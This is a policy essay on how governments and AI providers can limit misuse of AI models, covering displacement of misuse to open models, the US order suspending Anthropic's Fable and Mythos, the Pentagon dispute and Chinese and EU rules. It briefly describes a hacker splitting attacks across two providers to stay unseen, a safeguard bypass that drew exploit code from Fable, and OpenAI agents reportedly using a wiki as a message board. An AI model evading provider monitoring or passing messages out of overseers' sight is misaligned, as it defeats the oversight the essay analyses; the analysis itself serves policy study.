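A single hacker used Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in partly automated attacks on at least 14 companies, according to a report by OALABS Research that Lawfare describes. The researchers had a copy of the working directory from the compromised machine he used for the attacks. Neither AI company would normally see this much, because each keeps records only of its own model. Lawfare's account does not show that he used two models to avoid detection, and he may have found each better at something.

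Whatever the reason, dividing the work among providers makes misuse harder to recognise. If a user asks one company about a software weakness and another about remote access, neither can see the kind of pattern described earlier. Only the user sees the whole plan while it is under way. The victim and the police may reconstruct it later from the attack and from any computer the police seize.

Once one provider suspects somebody, other providers can help, and the House chairs recommend more sharing of information about threats. But searching for patterns across every company's conversations, rather than sharing details of a few suspects, would require a shared database that exposed millions of innocent people's chats. The search would still miss the steps the attacker had given to an open model.

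### Providers in other countries

The AI Act covers foreign companies that sell in the EU, so a provider cannot escape it just by moving its servers abroad. But a criminal group outside Europe can attack a European hospital with a model from a company that sells nothing in the EU. That company could see the misuse, and its own government might be able to demand the records, but the AI Office could only ask for help.

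Powers over a foreign company may also fail to affect what it publishes. Zhipu was already on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it, when it released GLM-5.3 for anyone to download. The House report adds that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. Such restrictions would shrink the gap for Western regulators, but those regulators would have no part in the decision and could not stop Beijing from reversing it.

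### How much misuse does supervision stop?

The share of all misuse that provider oversight stops is the product of three shares:

share stopped = share passing through supervised providers × share of that detected × share of detected misuse effectively stopped

Suppose 60% of misuse passes through supervised providers, they detect 70% of it, and they effectively stop half of what they detect:

0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.21, or 21%

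A regulator then makes the providers monitor more strictly, and detection rises to 95%. Some of the people misusing the models dislike the monitoring and switch to open models or resellers, so only 40% of misuse now passes through supervised providers:

0.4 × 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.19, or 19%

The providers have become much better at detection, but they stop less misuse than before. This is displacement: misuse moves to a place where nobody supervises it. The same example with 1,000 cases of misuse, all numbers invented, looks like this:

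| | Original monitoring | Stricter monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Pass through supervised providers | 600 | 400 |
| Detected | 420 | 380 |
| Effectively stopped | 210 | 190 |
| Not stopped | 790 | 810 |

The problem would not show up in a provider's own figures. The provider's detection rate has risen from 70% to 95%, and an auditor with test accounts would confirm that, but nobody has a record of the 200 cases that moved elsewhere.

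Stricter monitoring would still have helped if fewer people had left. The break-even point is the share at which the higher detection rate exactly makes up for the departures:

0.6 × 0.7 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.44

Supervised providers stop more misuse than before if more than 44% of misuse still passes through them. In the example, they could lose about a quarter of the people misusing their models and still stop as much misuse as before, but they lost a third, so they stop less.

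The calculation treats every case that a provider doesn't stop as equally harmful, which favours the pessimistic conclusion. People who leave a closed provider may end up with a weaker model, and some of their attacks will fail as a result. Stricter monitoring left 20 more cases unstopped (810 instead of 790) and displaced 200. If more than 20 of those 200 fail because the new model is too weak, stricter monitoring has reduced harm.

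If just over 10% of displaced users failed, the result would reverse. Invoice fraudsters probably wouldn't fail that often, because almost any recent model can write the letters they need. Attackers who need a model with the most advanced hacking skills might, as long as open models lag behind closed ones.

### Does supervision buy enough time?

Schneier on Security's *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* argues that big AI companies' guardrails will not work in the long term, because people will have small, cheap open models and groups of models that work together. The falling costs and the short lag support this prediction.

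Supporters of supervision can accept this limit and still want closed models supervised now. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the strongest closed models before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. Anthropic tried this in April 2026 by restricting Claude Mythos Preview to trusted organisations. These defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues, who consider GLM-5.3 comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete attacks. That gave the defenders about five months at most.

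It is harder to tell whether the time did any good. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported on 22 September that software makers had issued security fixes at record rates since June and that attacks had not yet risen comparably. Two months later the NCSC reported the marked rise in attacks. Attackers had been able to download GLM-5.3 since August, but the NCSC said they were exploiting familiar weaknesses with tools that gave them no new abilities. The rise is therefore weak evidence of whether the restricted release worked, since the release was meant to find unknown weaknesses.

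Finding a weakness early only helps if the fix reaches users before an attacker exploits it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested this risk with the Firefox browser, whose maker, Mozilla, publishes fixes before users receive them. GLM-5.3 worked backwards from the published fixes to the weaknesses and built working attacks on six recent releases, using about $1,000 of computing. If a closed model helps defenders find thousands of flaws, the published fixes may therefore also give people with open models thousands of clues for building attacks.

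Suppose an open model matches a closed one after 150 days. Developers need 60 days to find and fix a weakness with the closed model, and a careful company installs the fix within another 60, which is 30 days before the open model catches up. A hospital that takes 120 days to install it is exposed for 30 days, or longer if an attacker reads the published fix before the open model catches up. Supervision would be worth more to the hospital if the government spent those same months helping it update its systems.

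### What would settle the question?

The number of banned accounts can't show which view is right, because a ban looks the same whether the person gives up or moves to another model. Researchers would need evidence about what people do after they are banned.

Investigators could start with the people providers have already banned. Anthropic's study of 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity recorded what the users did before the ban. By comparing those users' malware and servers with those used in later attacks, investigators could estimate how many returned, how soon, and whether they did as much damage. If most reappeared within days, using open models and succeeding as often as before, supervision would be doing little more than moving them to other models. But it would be preventing harm, even without catching everyone, if many stopped or attempted only simpler attacks.

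Policy changes offer another test because providers seldom make them at the same time. When one company tightens its monitoring, researchers could check whether malicious use rises at its competitors, among resellers and on hosted open models. A rise that matched the fall at the first company would be strong evidence of displacement. Researchers would have to account for any new models released in the same weeks, since these also lead people to switch.

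Both tests require better records of attacks. Where investigators can tell, agencies such as the NCSC could report which model attackers used and whether they ran it themselves, bought access from a reseller or held an account with the provider. Total harm matters as well as the share of attacks that use open models. If that share grows while serious attacks become rarer, supervision may be working even though some attackers have switched to open models.

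To test whether restricting models buys time, researchers would look at each serious weakness that defenders find with a restricted model, and compare when most users had installed the fix with when an open model could first exploit the weakness. If the fix usually comes first, the delay is protecting people. The results would apply only to the kind of misuse studied, since security fixes don't prevent fraud such as convincing a client that a supplier has changed banks.

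## When do governments control access or use directly?

A government that doubts that providers can stop misuse may decide for itself who can use a model and for what. Governments have blocked models, banned particular uses and made users prove who they are. Two members of the US Congress have proposed outlawing a whole class of AI system. Some of these measures work even where a supervised provider can't see what users are doing, but others depend on the provider as much as oversight does, because only the company that runs a closed model can switch it off.

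### The order to withdraw Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent a letter ordering it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The letter gave no details of the security concern behind the order. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

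The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, presented the government's case that the method could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic answered that the vulnerabilities were minor and that every other model it tested could write the same code, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

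If those tests are right, the block kept very little from attackers. But they are the company's own tests and cover only the technique in Amazon's report. The government published no evidence to compare them with. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, noted that officials had relied on verbal evidence and that nobody had reported an expert-led evaluation.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

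By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. It had also promised the government early access to its most advanced models, prompt warnings about serious ways round their safeguards, and computing power for official tests. According to the government, Anthropic had turned down a request before the order, so the block achieved something the request had not. But by Anthropic's count, hundreds of millions of people had lost access to a model so that the company could fix one weakness.

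### Is remote use an export?

The Commerce Department did not publish its legal grounds. Rozenshtein thinks it most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which let it send a company an "is informed" letter that imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had previously enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

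How well the law applies depends on what the department was controlling. A model's weights are clearly technology, but a closed provider's customers never receive them. Controlling the weights would have affected only Anthropic's foreign staff, perhaps including people it needed to fix the weakness. The department could also argue that some of the model's answers, such as working attack code, are controlled technology. To justify cutting off all foreign use on that basis, it would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too unreliable to stop those answers.

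Rozenshtein doubts that using a model over the internet is itself an export. American export law has not traditionally covered foreign customers' use of online software. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that existing law does not clearly cover it. Anthropic complied and negotiated, which left the question open for the next order.

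### GPT-5.6 and de facto licensing

On the day Mythos partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies because the government had asked it to limit access. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the companies. OpenAI said only that it had told the government which companies were taking part. It added that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". The government cleared a wider release on 8 July.

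GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face that same month, so government approval did not mean the model was safe in every setting.

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing, because the government now decides what standards a leading model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. The June 2026 executive order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement, and Just Security pointed out that the administration could not lawfully have created one without authority from an existing statute or a new law from Congress.

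In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for Lawfare, Conner (2026) wrote that outsiders could not establish which models the secret voluntary framework covers, who has seen it, or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests American models.

The Cato Institute, which rarely sides with the Center for American Progress on regulation, also called the arrangement a "licensing system in disguise". Some evidence points against that description. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month, so its cooperation began before the order against Anthropic, and no published rule would have made it illegal to ignore the request to limit the release. But OpenAI had just seen the Commerce Department take a rival's models offline in one evening, and an "is informed" letter is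 a licence requirement. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also said his office had worked to "analyze and approve" Fable, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). "De facto licensing" seems a fair description, because companies are waiting for approval after seeing what can happen without it.

Some supporters of government review had warned about this. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) argued in May that without a settled, voluntary process, officials would improvise decisions under political pressure after a scare. They accepted that such a process would delay releases and let officials favour some companies as "trusted partners". The order against Anthropic came 17 days later, before the new review process was working.

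### Recalling a model in the European Union

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can request that a provider of a general-purpose model comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores the request risks the same fine as one that withholds documents.

The Commission can ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation of the model has raised serious and substantiated concern. For a recall, Article 93 sets only the general condition that the measure be necessary and appropriate. The AI Office may first open a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make any commitments the provider offers on systemic risk legally binding. Anthropic's promises to the US government in June were similar but voluntary.

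According to Cornelißen's report, the Commission raised the possibility of a recall in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents used the Austrian wiki as a message board. It had not announced one by early December. The warning may still have encouraged companies to answer the Commission's questions, although they already faced fines for refusing.

A European restriction would probably be less disruptive than the American order because it would apply to the EU market, which a provider can restrict roughly by billing address and internet connection. The American order required Anthropic to sort people by nationality, which an address or connection doesn't reveal. Some users would get around a European restriction by disguising their location.

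### Banning a use

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content depicting people without their consent. Fines for prohibited practices can reach 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher. For the provider in the earlier example, with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €1.4 billion, compared with €600 million for breaking the rules on general-purpose models.

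The ban is too new to judge by its results, but it suits this kind of misuse well. An app that undresses people in photographs usually advertises what it does, so a regulator can find it in an app store and test it without reading users' conversations or asking the model's provider for records. The ban also covers apps built on open-weight models, because the Act's exemption for open-source systems does not apply to prohibited practices.

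Enforcement is harder when somebody runs a model at home. The AI Act places no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so the police would have to rely on criminal law and on finding the images. Enforcement is also difficult with general-purpose image generators, because users may get forbidden images out of them despite their filters. To decide whether the company is at fault, the regulator will probably have to examine how good those filters were, which is a form of provider oversight.

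A similar ban would not stop the invoice fraud, because the letter-writing app has a legitimate purpose. A ban on generating any letters about a change of bank account would be easy to enforce, but it would also stop honest suppliers from generating them.

### Real names in China

China both identifies users and supervises providers. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer these services to the public in mainland China, including through an API. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Officials can inspect a company and require it to explain its training data and algorithms.

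Separate rules on synthetic media, in force since January 2023, require services to verify users' real identities, for example through a mobile number or identity card. A provider that discovers someone using its service for illegal activity must warn the user, restrict the service or end it, then keep records and report the matter to the authorities. This requirement goes further than any reporting duty in the United States or in Canada's bill.

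In the invoice fraud, these rules would give investigators a verified name instead of whatever the fraudster typed when he signed up. They would not make the fraud easier to notice, because the text of the letter would be the same.

A Chinese technical standard from 2024 requires models in registered services to refuse at least 95% of the test questions they should refuse and no more than 5% of those they should answer. The AI Act has no comparable figures. The limit on excessive refusals is sensible, since a provider under pressure can otherwise make its model refuse almost anything.

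But models must also refuse some political questions. The measures prohibit content that incites people to subvert state power, as well as content that promotes terrorism or violence. Real-name accounts and the duty to report therefore help the police find critics of the government as easily as fraudsters.

The rules apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so they do not identify people elsewhere who download Chinese open-weight models.

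### Banning a class of system

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

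The best argument for such a ban is that oversight of use starts too late. A provider can close a fraudster's account after the first fraudulent letter and still prevent most of the harm, but a superintelligent system might do irreversible damage before anyone used it as a product. A ban on development would also apply before a company could publish the weights, after which stopping that company would not stop others from using the model.

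The bill has to define the systems it bans, however. Reason magazine argued in November that it would criminalise AI systems that people already use. The ban would cover ordinary products if its list of precursor traits is too broad, and developers could design around it if the list is too narrow. An American ban would also leave foreign developers free to continue unless their governments agreed to something similar.

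Such a ban has little bearing on most downstream misuse. The models that write fraudulent letters and attack hospitals already exist.

### When the government is the customer

A provider's usage policies normally restrict its customers on the public's behalf. The dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, shows what can happen when the customer is the government.

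Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept its prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, and it refused on 26 February.

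On 3 March Hegseth formally found that using Claude in the department's systems was a supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), officials cited Anthropic's refusal and its ability to alter the model's guardrails and weights. They also said that an executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad had made them doubt that the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested that they had misunderstood the episode.

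Hegseth acted under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Decision | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation upheld, 2–1 |
| The department's motive, according to the court | Retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
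| Effect | Designation set aside | Claude stays excluded from the department's supply chain |

The San Francisco judge also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order barring military contractors from doing any business with the company, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic can therefore still sell to other agencies, and to contractors for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

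On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), expected that the full court would agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion remains in force until a court decides otherwise.

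The government has a serious argument that elected officials and the law should decide how a country fights, and that a commander cannot rely on software whose maker might object halfway through an operation. The majority called the prospect of constrained models shutting down unexpectedly and causing operations to fail "deeply sobering". Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch". The judges answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the department could not keep using an old one for ever.

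The department could have addressed that worry by buying from another supplier. Designating Anthropic a security risk went further because it also stopped contractors from using Claude in the department's work. The majority held that the law does not require a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant the law to cover subversive and deceptive acts, and warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

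The majority's reading is especially awkward for provider oversight because a provider must be able to change its guardrails and cut off a customer to stop misuse, and the department cited much the same abilities as reasons to exclude Anthropic. Three months later, the US government's export-control order made Anthropic do to allied governments what the department had said no supplier should be able to do to the United States, as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* observes.

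### Speed and reach

Direct control is fastest when a provider does not want to act. The Commerce Department's letter took effect the same evening, while a European Commission fine normally takes at least weeks and a lawsuit may take years. But a provider can remove one dangerous user much faster than any government, since it can close the account without anyone's permission.

Blocking a closed model cuts off everyone who uses it, including people the provider cannot identify who use it through resellers or downstream apps. But the June order could not have disabled downloaded copies of Fable if Anthropic had published the weights. Rules on uses and users can also apply to open-weight models, if someone can find the person or app breaking the rules.

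### Honest users cut off

The earlier example of a provider with 10 million accounts, 100 of them malicious, shows how imprecise a block is. Everyone the provider's detector flags loses access. The middle row assumes that attackers have found a serious way around the safeguards, so the detector catches only 10% of them.

| Response | Malicious accounts cut off | Honest accounts cut off |
|---|---|---|
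| Detector working normally | 95 | About 10,000 |
| Detector after a serious bypass | 10 | About 10,000 |
| Block the whole model | 100 | 9,999,900 |

When the detector works, a block stops five more attackers and cuts off nearly 10 million more honest customers, or about 2 million for each additional attacker. After a serious bypass, it stops 90 more attackers and cuts off about 111,000 honest customers for each one. That could be justified for a few weeks if one of the 90 might disable a power grid, but not if they write fake invoices. If the attackers can move to an equally good model, as Anthropic's tests suggested they could in June, the block achieves much less than the table shows.

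The case for a block therefore depends on how serious the bypass is, and Anthropic and the government disagreed about that. Anthropic has since proposed scoring a bypass by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others can discover it. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. A shared scale would help officials explain a decision, but the developers drafting this one would benefit from low scores.

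Errors under provider oversight are smaller, whether a provider bans a legitimate customer or misses a fraudster. The customer can appeal or use another company's model, and the fraudster harms a limited number of people. The worst failure occurs when a provider underestimates a catastrophic danger because withdrawing the model would cost it too much. Regulators should be able to act in that case without waiting for the provider to change its mind.

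### Secrecy and abuse of power

Secrecy depends more on how a government acts than on whether it acts directly. The EU's ban on explicit images is a public rule that applies to every company, while the order against Anthropic came in an unpublished letter to the company, and the framework that followed is secret. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how decisions about access are moving from open politics into national security, where outsiders are less able to question them. Officials do have reason to withhold a working attack method, just as a provider has reason to withhold details of its classifiers.

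A government that can switch models off can make demands in exchange for leaving them on. The James Madison Institute, a free-market advocacy group, argues that companies waiting for approval will make concessions, and that a government could move from asking about hacking to asking about political speech. Conner imagines an administration that secretly gives one party early access to a new model before an election. Neither has evidence that such things have happened. But the worry is hard to dismiss, because a judge found that the administration that issued the export-control order had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the order.

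Supporters of direct control can reply that provider oversight leaves much power with unelected companies. A provider decides which customers to trust, whose conversations to read and which uses to forbid, and it can change those decisions for commercial reasons, whereas voters can at least remove a government. This argument is strongest when the government acts under a published law and courts can review its actions.

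Several critics of the June order accept that the government needs the power to block a model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power days before the letter arrived, with protection against political favouritism. Conner would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a vote in Congress to override the restriction. Under such a law with a 14-day limit on emergency blocks, the Commerce Department could still have acted on the evening of 12 June, but it would have had to show a judge its evidence by 26 June or let Fable return.
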